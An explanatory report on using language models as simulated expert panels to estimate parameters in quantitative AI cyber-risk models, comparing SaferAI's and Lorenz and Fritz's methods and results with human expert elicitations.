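# Language models as estimators of parameters in AI risk models

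## Which numbers does an AI risk model need, and why ask a language model for them?

A quantitative AI risk model describes how an AI system could contribute to a harm and splits that path into separate quantities, called parameters. Analysts give each parameter a value and combine the values to estimate the expected harm. Some values come from crime statistics and incident reports. Many others cannot be taken from records because they concern what attackers would achieve with AI systems that are new or do not yet exist. Risk analysts in other industries ask panels of human experts for estimates when data are lacking. Since 2025, researchers have also asked large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly in work on cyberattacks.

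Interest in these risk models grew out of dissatisfaction with how AI developers manage risk. A developer typically tests what its system can do and adds safeguards once a result crosses a threshold. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that such tests measure a source of risk and not the risk itself. A higher score on a set of hacking exercises is a warning sign, but nobody can tell from it how much more damage to expect, or whether a given safeguard prevents enough of it. American aviation rules require that certain catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A comparable rule for AI would need an estimate of harm.

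### Four factors and their product

SaferAI's models of cyberattacks multiply four factors:

*expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year to attack small companies, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. That gives 2,000 attempts, 20 successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year. If an AI system doubles the groups' success rate, the damage rises to $20 million. The same happens if it leaves the success rate alone but draws in ten more groups. A defender would want to respond differently to these two changes, and a model that keeps the factors separate shows the difference between them.

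The probability of success is a probability parameter, so it lies between 0 and 1. The other factors are count parameters, although damage is a sum of money, and they have no upper limit. This difference matters because an error in any factor changes the result in proportion. If an expert estimates 30 groups when there are 10, the expected damage triples. If a step succeeds 80% of the time, overestimating its probability can raise the expected damage by at most 25%.

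Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors vary independently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two situations are equally likely. In one, 5 groups succeed 0.5% of the time; in the other, 15 groups succeed 1.5% of the time. The averages are still 10 groups and 1%, but the expected damage is now $12.5 million, because the larger number of groups coincides with the higher success rate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model this link between the number of groups and the success rate, although more groups would presumably try an attack that works more often.

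### Conditional probabilities and the tables that hold them

The SaferAI models estimate each step of an attack separately. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour under 14 aims, or "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving between machines inside a network. The questions concern conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The 1% in the example could arise if 20% of attempts get into the network, 50% of those obtain administrator rights, and 10% of those encrypt the victim's data, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01.

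Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, write each of these terms as P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), the probability of succeeding at step *i*, given success at the previous step and an AI system with benchmark result B. The experts need to consider only the preceding step, because in these models an attack that fails at any step fails entirely. If either of two independent methods is enough for a step, the probability of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), where A and B here stand for success with each method. For example, methods with a 20% and a 10% chance of success give a combined chance of 28%, because adding the two to get 30% would double-count the cases in which both work.

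A Bayesian network combines all of this in a graph. Each uncertain quantity is a node, with an arrow to it from every quantity it directly depends on. When a node has a limited number of states, a conditional probability table lists their probabilities, with one row for each combination of states of the quantities that point to it. A small SaferAI pilot study provides real values for such a table. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully, depending on the help available to it. The malware was one step in an attack on a large American company.

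| Help available to the group | Malware succeeds | Malware fails |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 25% | 75% |
| A language model of early 2025 | 30–35% | 65–70% |
| A language model that solves practically all of the benchmark | 40–65% | 35–60% |

The experts gave the lower two values in the middle column. The 25% came from professional forecasters in a separate study, and the last column is the remainder. To run the network, an analyst needs a single probability or a distribution over probabilities in each cell, and so must still convert the ranges into one of these.

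Tables like this grow quickly. If the success of the malware also depended on whether the target's defences were weak or strong, the table would have six rows instead of three. If it depended on two benchmarks with five levels each, the table would have 25. SaferAI keeps the number down by tying each parameter to only one benchmark.

### Baseline, uplift and capability indicators

The first row of the table gives the baseline, the parameter's value when attackers get no real help from AI. The uplift is the change from the baseline to a row below it. According to the experts' figures, a language model from early 2025 gave the criminals an uplift of 5 to 10 percentage points.

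Baseline values are easier to estimate than uplift values because there are historical data for them, while no one has a similar body of incidents to check uplift values against. SaferAI's researchers estimate baselines from incident reports, government agencies and security companies, then have an expert review the result. To test whether this review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, added made-up justifications, and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer and one model, but it suggests that a specialist can spot a bad baseline value.

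The uplift depends on what the AI system can do, which the SaferAI work measures by the hardest benchmark task that the system can solve. The system must succeed more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones, and mostly fail on harder ones. The tasks come from two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 exercises from hacking competitions and rates each one's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them. The researchers pick about five tasks from easy to hard, each representing one capability level. Experts then estimate the parameter's value, assuming that a given task is the hardest the system can solve.

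This design is attractive because the experts' answers can be reused when a new AI system appears. The analyst runs the benchmark on the new system and looks up the corresponding row. However, the experts have to infer a system's general abilities from a competition exercise, and then infer from those abilities how useful it would be in an attack on a real company. For some steps of an attack, the connection to the benchmark is weak. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they used the two technical benchmarks for that step as well.

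### What it costs to ask people

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from experts. Its best-known form is the Delphi study, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts may then revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds.

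SaferAI uses a variant with the name IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Each expert gives four numbers per question:

- a best guess;
- the lowest plausible value;
- the highest plausible value; and
- a confidence that the truth lies between the two.

The experts then discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they estimate again. They don't have to agree, because the researchers combine the final answers mathematically. The researchers turn each expert's numbers into probability distributions, and a computer draws values from these many thousands of times, taking all the parameters in each draw from the same expert. The result is a spread of possible annual damages.

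Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The SaferAI pilot was about as small as an elicitation can be. It covered one parameter at five capability levels in a two-hour online workshop, and paid $200 to each expert who could accept payment. Even so, only seven of the twenty people invited answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

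A complete risk model is a much larger job. The SaferAI cyber report contains nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. The human panel worked on only one, the model of ransomware against small companies. It has ten parameters and five capability levels, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round, or 100 over two rounds, and gives a range, a confidence level and written reasons for each. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for this model, and nine accepted. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about the uplift of any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. Each model still takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. If the other eight models were the same size, an expert who worked through all nine would make 450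 estimates per round.

Experts could instead estimate the annual damage directly, which would require far fewer numbers. Murray and colleagues prefer smaller questions because they are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from, but they concede that this approach loses some accuracy. An expert who judges an attack as a whole can allow for routes that no one wrote down, whereas a model with explicit steps leaves them out. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same step, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent attack. Adding detail makes the model more expensive as well.

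### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry met the same problem decades earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its first probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975, and critics faulted it partly for its handling of uncertainty. Its successor, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, covered five American power plants and defined risk much as SaferAI does, as the frequency of accidents times their consequences. Core meltdowns are so rare that parts of the analysis had little or no operating data to draw on, so the NRC used a formal process to elicit expert judgment for those parts. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from two American national laboratories and the University of Southern California, this process allowed the study to include the full uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study lacked.

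According to Lorenz and Fritz, the study involved several hundred experts, hundreds of parameters and several years of work. The NRC issued drafts in 1987 and 1989 before the final version, and tightened the elicitation procedure after reviewers criticised the first draft. A regulator can justify that much work for reactors that will run for decades, but an AI system may have a successor within months.

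The NRC also learned to be careful with the results. In its guidance on nuclear waste, *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) insist that elicitation is no substitute for data that one could reasonably collect, and that expert judgment brings together existing knowledge but doesn't create new knowledge. They also describe two large studies of earthquake hazard at American reactor sites that relied on expert judgment and used essentially the same data. The results differed significantly, generally because the two teams had combined the experts' answers differently.

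A language model can answer thousands of questions in a short time, and an analyst can repeat the whole exercise when new evidence arrives or someone disputes an assumption. A human panel gives its estimates at one point in time, and there is rarely money to reconvene it. There is also some reason to expect sensible answers from language models, since they have learned from large amounts of text that includes security research and threat reports. But Lorenz and Fritz, who favour the approach, warn that the models can produce confident estimates with poor grounding, and that their developers do not explicitly train them to reason about probabilities. The approach appealed to SaferAI because the nine risk models needed thousands of estimates and the human panel had covered only one of the models.

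### Forecasts and latent rates

It is hard to tell whether the answers are any good because of the kind of quantity involved. A forecast, by contrast, concerns an event that will eventually happen or not. If the question is "Will this hospital report a ransomware attack before the end of the year?", someone can score the answer on 1 January. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the attack occurs and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. Scores over a few hundred questions distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

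Most parameters in a risk model are different. One example is the probability that a criminal group with a certain AI system gets past a certain kind of defence. Lorenz and Fritz describe this as a conditional rate over a space of assumptions. It is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. One attack provides almost no evidence about it. A failure has a 99% chance if the success rate is 1% and a 97% chance if the rate is 3%, so observing one barely favours the lower rate. Even 200 attempts under identical conditions would not reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 2%. The first produces two successes on average and the second produces four, but a true rate of 1% still produces four or more about one time in seven. Real attacks take place under varying conditions, and victims never notice many of the failures. The AI system may also be hypothetical, with a combination of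 abilities that no actual system has.

SaferAI's researchers distinguish less sharply between estimation and forecasting. The cyber report treats its estimates as a type of forecasting, since they concern the uplift that will follow once AI systems reach a given level. This view has some merit. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no rise, that counts against the model. But this tests only the product of all the factors. It cannot show which parameter was wrong, and the total can be right even if the model overestimates the number of attackers and underestimates their success rate, because the two errors can cancel out.

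Researchers who want to test an LLM estimator, a language model prompted to supply such values, therefore have to do so indirectly. Lorenz and Fritz look for failures that would disqualify any estimator, such as wrong answers about similar quantities that have been measured, or answers that stay the same when the relevant evidence changes. They count agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, because the experts don't know the true values either. Human estimates can also vary considerably. In the pilot study, those for a single step ranged from 40% to 65% for the most capable AI systems.

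## How is a language model made to produce an estimate?

An LLM estimator is an ordinary commercial language model with a carefully written prompt. SaferAI and Lorenz and Fritz did not train their own models. Their prompts give the model a role, the known facts about a parameter and a series of instructions, and the model returns a number with reasons for it. SaferAI uses these first answers directly, while Lorenz and Fritz add a second round in which the simulated experts receive a summary of each other's answers.

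### SaferAI's procedure

For the cyber report, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. The model goes through the same sequence for each parameter, capability level and persona (the short description of an expert whose role it plays):

1. It receives the persona, the parameter's baseline value and the description of a benchmark task. The prompt states that a hypothetical AI system can solve this task and all easier ones.
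2. It breaks the task into the steps needed to solve it and rates their difficulty.
3. It reasons about what a system with those abilities could do for an attacker, and gives a first estimate.
4. It sets a range around the estimate and works out what that range would imply in practice.
5. It gives a final estimate and a summary of its reasons.

The second step exists because benchmark descriptions can be as short as one sentence. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues worry that the model would otherwise not understand the task well enough to infer anything from it. For Cybench tasks, they also supply the time the fastest human team needed. In the fourth step, the model checks its first answer for overconfidence or underconfidence before giving a final number.

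One step in the ransomware model for small companies is obtaining administrator rights, which has a baseline of 70%. Claude gives faster searches for common configuration errors as one reason to expect an uplift. It also gives reasons not to expect one, including that the baseline is already high because these criminals find most such openings, and that better technique does not help where a company has set its permissions properly.

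The five personas are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. (The appendix titles the last one "Security Software Developer" but describes a compliance officer.) Each has a professional background, a bias and a way of analysing problems. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, helped write profiles of this kind. Barrett and colleagues had used 50 much shorter profiles in an earlier study of AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. SaferAI used five to save computing time, and made them more detailed so that they would differ more from one another.

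The instructions that define the personas could themselves lead the panel to produce low estimates. The defensive specialist has a bias towards "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and the compliance officer is "risk-averse". None of the five is a professional attacker, although the sample profile in the methodology paper is a "red team operator", who attacks companies with their permission to find weaknesses. But the effect may be small. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced a similar set with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates for SaferAI's pilot study moved by only two to three percentage points on average.

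Language models also help to build the scale on which the estimates depend. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a model rank its tasks in four ways:

- by giving each task a difficulty score;
- by estimating how long a human would need;
- by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task; and
- by repeatedly removing the hardest.

They merged the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position in each list and adds them up. A cybersecurity expert then independently ranked some of the tasks as a check. An error in the merged ranking would affect every parameter that depends on BountyBench.

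SaferAI's procedure has only one round. Murray and colleagues tried combining the answers and asking again, but the quality of the estimates did not change significantly. They note that human Delphi studies usually benefit from further rounds. The difference is plausible because people in a discussion can share something that only one of them knows, whereas five personas running on the same model all draw on the same training text.

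Finally, one cybersecurity expert checked all the uplift values for implausible ones. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the model for small companies alone produces 250 estimates, 50 from each persona, and SaferAI's test with falsified numbers covered only baseline values, which are easier to check than uplift values.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz put language models in every role of a Delphi study, including the facilitator's. People only specify the problem and supply the evidence. The estimate of panelist *j* in round *r* is

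*q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)*

Here *M* is the language model, *Q* the quantity being estimated, *E* the evidence, *πⱼ* the panelist's persona and *F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾* the feedback from the previous round. *F⁽⁰⁾* is empty because there is no feedback before the first round. All panelists receive the same question and evidence, so if they run on the same model, their first answers can differ only because of their personas and randomness in text generation.

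The mediator, a language model with a different prompt, provides the feedback. It receives the first-round estimates and reasons without the panelists' identities, and writes a neutral summary of the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement. Its instructions forbid it to recommend a value. Each panelist reads the summary, then confirms or revises its estimate with a brief justification. The estimates usually move closer together as a result.

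When Lorenz and Fritz reproduced human studies, they used five panelists and two rounds to match the human experts. They also let each panelist see its earlier answers as it moved from one parameter to the next, as a human expert could. An analyst who prefers independent answers can start a new conversation for every question, but answers to related questions may then be less consistent.

The last step is to combine the panel's answers into one. Lorenz and Fritz take the mean for most single values and the median where the answers are skewed. In an invented example, five panelists put the number of criminal groups at 20, 25, 27, 30 and 175. The answer of 175 roughly doubles the mean, to 55, but barely changes the median, which is 27. The median is not always better, because it is barely affected by an extreme answer even if that panelist has noticed something important. The choice between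 mean and median matters most for count parameters.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

In both procedures, the model writes its estimate as a number. But a language model also calculates probabilities as it generates text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A researcher can therefore ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability of the token "yes".

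This works less well for the parameters of a risk model. Many are quantities, such as a success rate or the number of criminal groups, and estimating a quantity through yes-or-no questions would take a long series of them ("More than 20 groups?", "More than 30?"). Reasoning before the answer also makes the token's probability a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If the model has just written that the evidence points to about 30%, the token "30" is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning could easily have gone another way.

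Running the same prompt many times would show more of the variation in a model's answers. Murray and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of tokens is, to 1.0 to get varied answers. But they collect only one estimate per persona, so when two personas disagree, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the personas or from chance.

### What a run costs

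Lorenz and Fritz reproduced SaferAI's human study of ransomware against small companies with two models:

| Model | Calls | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 100 | $10.94 | 10.7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 100 | $75.59 | 10.8 minutes |

The study uses five panelists and two rounds to produce 500 estimates. Each estimate costs about 2 cents with GPT-5.1 and 15 cents with Opus 4.1. The smaller pilot study cost $1.69 and took five minutes with GPT-5.1. Human experts need up to a month of part-time work for one risk model.

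These sums cover only the use of the models. The replication started from worksheets that SaferAI had prepared for its human experts, with the attack broken into steps and the baselines filled in. Someone still has to prepare such worksheets for each new risk model, and a specialist has to check them. Language models make the final estimation stage almost free, so preparation becomes the main expense.

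Lorenz and Fritz also reran a 2019 elicitation about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, and added measurements made after the original study ended. The new evidence lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11 to 28%. One run of that study with GPT-5.1 cost about $17.

### From an estimate to a distribution

SaferAI uses the same method for humans and personas to turn each best guess and range into a probability distribution. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the mode (the most likely value) because research on elicitation has found that experts tend to give the mode when asked for a single number.

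For probability parameters they use the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. Its mode is (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) and its mean is α/(α + β). Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 30% and is 90% confident that the true value lies between 17% and 49%. A beta distribution with α = 7 and β = 15 fits these answers well. Its mode is 6/20, or 30%, and its mean is 7/22, or about 32%. The mean is a little higher because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

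For counts and damages, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution. This is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*, with its mode at *m* and its mean fixed at

*μ = (a + 4m + b)/6*

For example, a count with a minimum of 10, a mode of 27 and a maximum of 60 has a mean of (10 + 4 × 27 + 60)/6, or about 29.7. (The mode is GPT-5.1's median estimate for the number of criminal groups at the highest capability level; the limits are invented.) If the maximum were 120, the mean would rise to about 39.7, even though the best guess had not changed. A computer chooses the limits *a* and *b* so that the range between the expert's lowest and highest values contains the stated share of the distribution. The limits usually lie outside that range.

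The dependence on the limits had a strange effect on SaferAI's results. In two of the nine models, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, AI systems of 2025 appeared to *reduce* the expected damage. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. In some answers, Claude stated that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Claude also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges it was given, which lowered the mean.

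The baseline number of groups in the ransomware model for small companies shows how this can happen. Its most likely value is 10, with a low estimate of 1 and a high estimate of 40. If these serve as the mode and limits of a PERT distribution, the mean is 13.5. If a persona then raises the best guess to 12 and gives a range from 8 to 16, the mean falls to 12, even though the persona expects more groups than before. Analysts could avoid this by asking for the change from the baseline and applying it to the whole baseline distribution.

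### Drawing one expert at a time

Once all the distributions are in place, the analyst sets the capability level and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which makes repeated random draws from the distributions. Each draw takes all its values from a single expert or persona, chosen with equal probability.

Drawing all the parameters from one expert at a time keeps each expert's view of the attack intact. Pooling each parameter across the panel first would be simpler, but it would lose the link between each expert's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups and a success rate of 1%, while another expects 30 groups and 3%. With 200 attempts per group and $500,000 of damage per success, their models give $10 million and $90 million a year, with an average of $50 million. If the computer drew the two parameters independently, it would also pair 10 groups with 3% and 30 groups with 1%, combinations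 that neither expert believes in. Both give $30 million, so the average would fall to $40 million.

The resulting spread describes uncertainty about the average annual damage, not the variation from one year to the next. If 5% of the draws exceed $100 million, the estimated chance that the long-run average exceeds that figure is 5%. The chance that damage in a single year exceeds it could be higher or lower. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately, because their method probably underestimates them.

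The choice of capability level also requires judgment. To represent the best AI of October 2025 in the models that Claude had filled in, Murray and colleagues set the Cybench level to a task that took the fastest human team 43 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of the tasks in that range of difficulty, short of the nine in ten required by the human experts' instructions. It met that standard only on tasks that took humans less than 21 minutes, which would have meant choosing an 11-minute task instead. The published results for "current" AI may therefore reflect a somewhat stronger system than existed at the time.

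### Combining models with human experts

For eight of its nine risk models, SaferAI used language models instead of a human panel. This design saves the most money and provides estimates for risk models that would otherwise have none. It also gives the least protection against errors that all of the language model's personas share.

A language model could instead join a human panel as an *extra panelist*. It would answer the same questions, and its reasons would go into the anonymous summary with everyone else's. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 experiment by Mueller and colleagues with a hybrid panel, in which the AI's ratings correlated moderately with the humans' and had a positive bias. In SaferAI's simulation, one model added to nine human experts contributes a tenth of the draws. If the analyst instead adds five personas of that model as separate experts, its share rises to 5 in 14, or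 36%, although the panel has gained only one new source of knowledge.

The third option is a *first draft*. The model proposes values and reasons, and human experts correct them. This saves the experts time and lets them concentrate on the parameters that matter most. The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Murray and colleagues raise this concern about their own baselines, which experts reviewed only after SaferAI had filled them in. They suggest an alternative that would take more work, in which several experts build models separately and then look for consensus. The review of Claude's uplift values carries the same risk, because the reviewer looked for implausible numbers and did not produce independent ones. One remedy would be for experts to estimate a sample of the parameters themselves before they see the draft.

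Confidentiality limits all three designs. Murray and colleagues note that much of the data they want is not public, partly because companies keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations. An organisation that holds such data may be unwilling or legally unable to send it to a commercial AI provider. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Open-weight models need not be much worse at this work. Two of the three that Lorenz and Fritz tested predicted benchmark results about as well as the commercial models did.

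### How SaferAI wants its numbers used

Murray and colleagues do not recommend using the exact numbers in the cyber report for decisions. They call the use of LLM estimators experimental and want further validation first. They think the results can already help with relative questions, such as which kinds of attack deserve attention first. This is reasonable if Claude underestimates all counts by the same proportion, but the ranking of the attacks could be wrong if it underestimates some counts more than others.

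The risk models will also need updating as crime changes. Ransom payments vary widely from year to year, and at least one major ransomware group has largely switched from encrypting victims' data to only stealing it. Murray and colleagues expect to revise some of their models and retire others. They also promised to publish the code and prompts for the simulated panels, which would let other researchers rerun the estimates with a different language model or set of personas.

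## How close do the models come to human experts?

Language models and human experts give similar estimates of how likely each step of a cyberattack is to succeed. They differ much more on how many criminals will attack and how often. Because a risk model multiplies its parameters, a few such disagreements can lead to different overall risk estimates even if the models and experts agree closely on everything else.

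### SaferAI's own comparison

SaferAI could compare people with a language model only on ransomware against small companies, the one scenario its nine human experts had covered. The experts made two rounds of estimates, and between rounds they discussed their answers in an online workshop moderated by superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). Murray and colleagues then compared the experts' results with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

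On probability parameters, Claude's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Murray and colleagues do not specify whether these are relative differences or percentage points, which matters when the probabilities of an attack's steps are multiplied together. For example, an attack with six steps that each succeed half the time works 1.6% of the time. Claude's estimate would be 1.1% if it rated every step 6% lower in relative terms (47%), and 0.7% if it rated every step 6 percentage points lower (44%). The errors may partly cancel out, because Claude could overestimate some steps and underestimate others.

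Claude's estimates of counts and damages were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. If two parameters are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference, and the totals differ by about that much. At both capability levels, the experts expected a much larger rise in damage than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder.

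A few very high answers may explain some of this gap. The experts disagreed far more about counts than about probabilities, and their disagreement about counts grew with the capability level. The mean damage calculated from their answers is above the 75th percentile of the simulated draws, so a minority of the draws accounts for much of the mean.

Murray and colleagues conclude that Claude may systematically underestimate total risk. They also cite earlier experiments in which language models tended to agree with the more conservative human experts. Quarks and colleagues describe these experiments in a companion technical report (2025).

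The other eight scenarios have only Claude's estimates. If Claude underestimates counts there too, the published damages are too low, but multiplying them by a fixed number would not correct them, for two reasons. First, the gap grew with the capability level, so the estimates probably also understate how quickly damage rises as AI improves. Second, SaferAI measured the gap for only one kind of criminal and one kind of victim. State espionage is very different, and there is far less public data on how many operations take place, so the error there could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

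Low counts also distort estimates of how much each factor contributes to the rise in damage. SaferAI divides the rise among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each one's increase. If AI triples both the number of groups and their success rate, each factor accounts for half of the rise. But if Claude estimates only a 50% increase in the number of groups, the success rate appears to account for 73%. SaferAI finds that the number of attempts per group is not the main cause of a change in damage in any of the nine models. Claude gives plausible reasons for this, including the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks, but a general tendency to give low counts could produce the same finding.

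### Two human panels that disagreed

Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the original study, two separate groups of experts answered the same question about malware, with the same baseline of 25%. The table shows each group's average final answer, calculated from the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

| Hardest task the AI system can solve | Time for the fastest human team | Panel A | Panel B |
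|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Compared with Panel A's estimates, GPT-5.1's were 5.0 points away, and Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away and generally higher. Lorenz and Fritz stress that GPT-5.1 was closer to a human panel than the two panels were to each other.

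This is true, but it depends on the choice of panel. Lorenz and Fritz do not give the models' distance from Panel B, although their other figures put limits on it. GPT-5.1 is 5.0 points from Panel A, which is 16.6 points from Panel B, so GPT-5.1 must be between 11.6 and 21.6 points from Panel B. Opus 4.1 could be as much as 29.4 points from Panel B, and would be exactly that far if its estimates were above Panel A's at every level.

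More data on GPT-5.1 cannot resolve the panels' disagreement. Panel A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Panel B thought that a competition exercise isolates one problem, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. GPT-5.1's estimates fit Panel A's view, but nobody knows whether that view is correct.

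The panels were also very small. For the three hardest tasks, Panel A's averages come from three people and Panel B's from two. Panel members also influenced each other. On the last task, one member of Panel B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. In a different group, the same expert might have given a higher number.

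A crude rule can come close to such a panel. An analyst who ignored AI altogether and answered 25% every time would be only about 6 points from Panel B on average, nearly as close as GPT-5.1 is to Panel A. But the same rule would miss Panel A by about 23 points, so GPT-5.1 must have used the task descriptions to get as close to Panel A as it did.

The models and the experts differed most on Unbreakable, a task in which the solver must get around a list of forbidden characters in a Python program. The models estimated 51 to 61%, while the two human panels estimated 30 to 39%. This task accounts for at least about half of GPT-5.1's total distance from Panel A. Some experts suspected that the task was tedious rather than difficult, and that the time humans took to solve it therefore overstated the skill required. One also noted that much has already been written about this kind of trick. Lorenz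 and Fritz suggest that this may explain the gap, in which case the models relied too heavily on the solving time.

### Counting attackers

In Lorenz and Fritz's replication of the ransomware study, the same two models' probability estimates were again close to the human medians. Their estimates of the ransom payment were far too low at first, mainly because most simulated panelists misread the question. The models' estimates differed more from the experts' on the two count parameters, the number of criminal groups and the number of attempts per group, and better wording would not obviously remove this difference.

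The table shows the panels' medians at the highest capability level, where the AI system can solve every benchmark task. The last column uses the invented success rate (1%) and damage per success ($500,000) from the beginning of this report, so its values differ only because the counts differ.

| | Groups | Attempts per group | Attempts a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | $10 million |
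| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 | $42 million |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | $60 million |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 | $788 million |

GPT-5.1's total is 30% below the experts' total, and Opus 4.1's is 13 times the experts' total. The two models had the same information and almost the same instructions, yet their totals differ by a factor of 19. A company or regulator that commissioned only one of these panels would not see this disagreement.

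Multiplying medians is only an illustration, because the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians. SaferAI's expected damage is an average over its experts, so the mean matters more, and the human mean is much higher than the human median. The experts' mean estimate of the number of groups at this level was 52 in the first round, while their median in the second round was 30. Some experts may have lowered their answers between rounds, but a single high answer could also cause the difference.

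The first-round means also show how the comparison changes with the capability level. Multiplying them gives these numbers of attempts a year:

| | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2,600 | 8,400 |
| Human experts | 7,800 | 27,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3,700 | 170,700 |

By this measure, GPT-5.1's figure is 69% below the experts' at the highest level, not 30%. Opus 4.1's figure is less than half the experts' at the lowest level and more than six times theirs at the highest.

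These figures partly explain why SaferAI found its model's estimates too low while Lorenz and Fritz found those of one of their models far too high. SaferAI compared totals that depend on means, whereas Lorenz and Fritz mostly compared medians. On means, GPT-5.1's counts are well below the experts', the same pattern SaferAI found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The only exception is Opus 4.1 at high capability levels.

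The personas probably don't explain that exception. Lorenz and Fritz adapted theirs from SaferAI's, including the defensive specialist and the compliance officer, and Opus 4.1 still predicted 175 groups. The format of the questions may have contributed. SaferAI asked Claude about one capability level at a time. In the replication, 100 calls to the model produced 500 estimates, so each answer must have covered several levels. Murray and colleagues suspect that seeing all the tasks together encouraged their human experts to raise their estimates from one task to the next, and the same could have happened to Opus 4.1. But GPT-5.1's estimates stayed low in the same format, so the choice of model probably matters more. Separating the two effects would require running the same model through both procedures.

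An analyst cannot tell from the models' reasons which of them is right. At the highest level, both models mentioned the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement, the limited capacity of ransomware rental services, and a shortage of new victims. GPT-5.1 then described the AI system as something like an experienced assistant, and its panel's average was about 2.7 times the baseline number of groups. Opus 4.1 thought that AI would open the technical side of the crime to many more people, and its panel's average was about 18 times the baseline. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model sort 1,862 written reasons, from people and models, by the kinds of argument they contained. After accounting for the panel and the parameter, they found that the kinds of argument explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

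### Melting ice sheets

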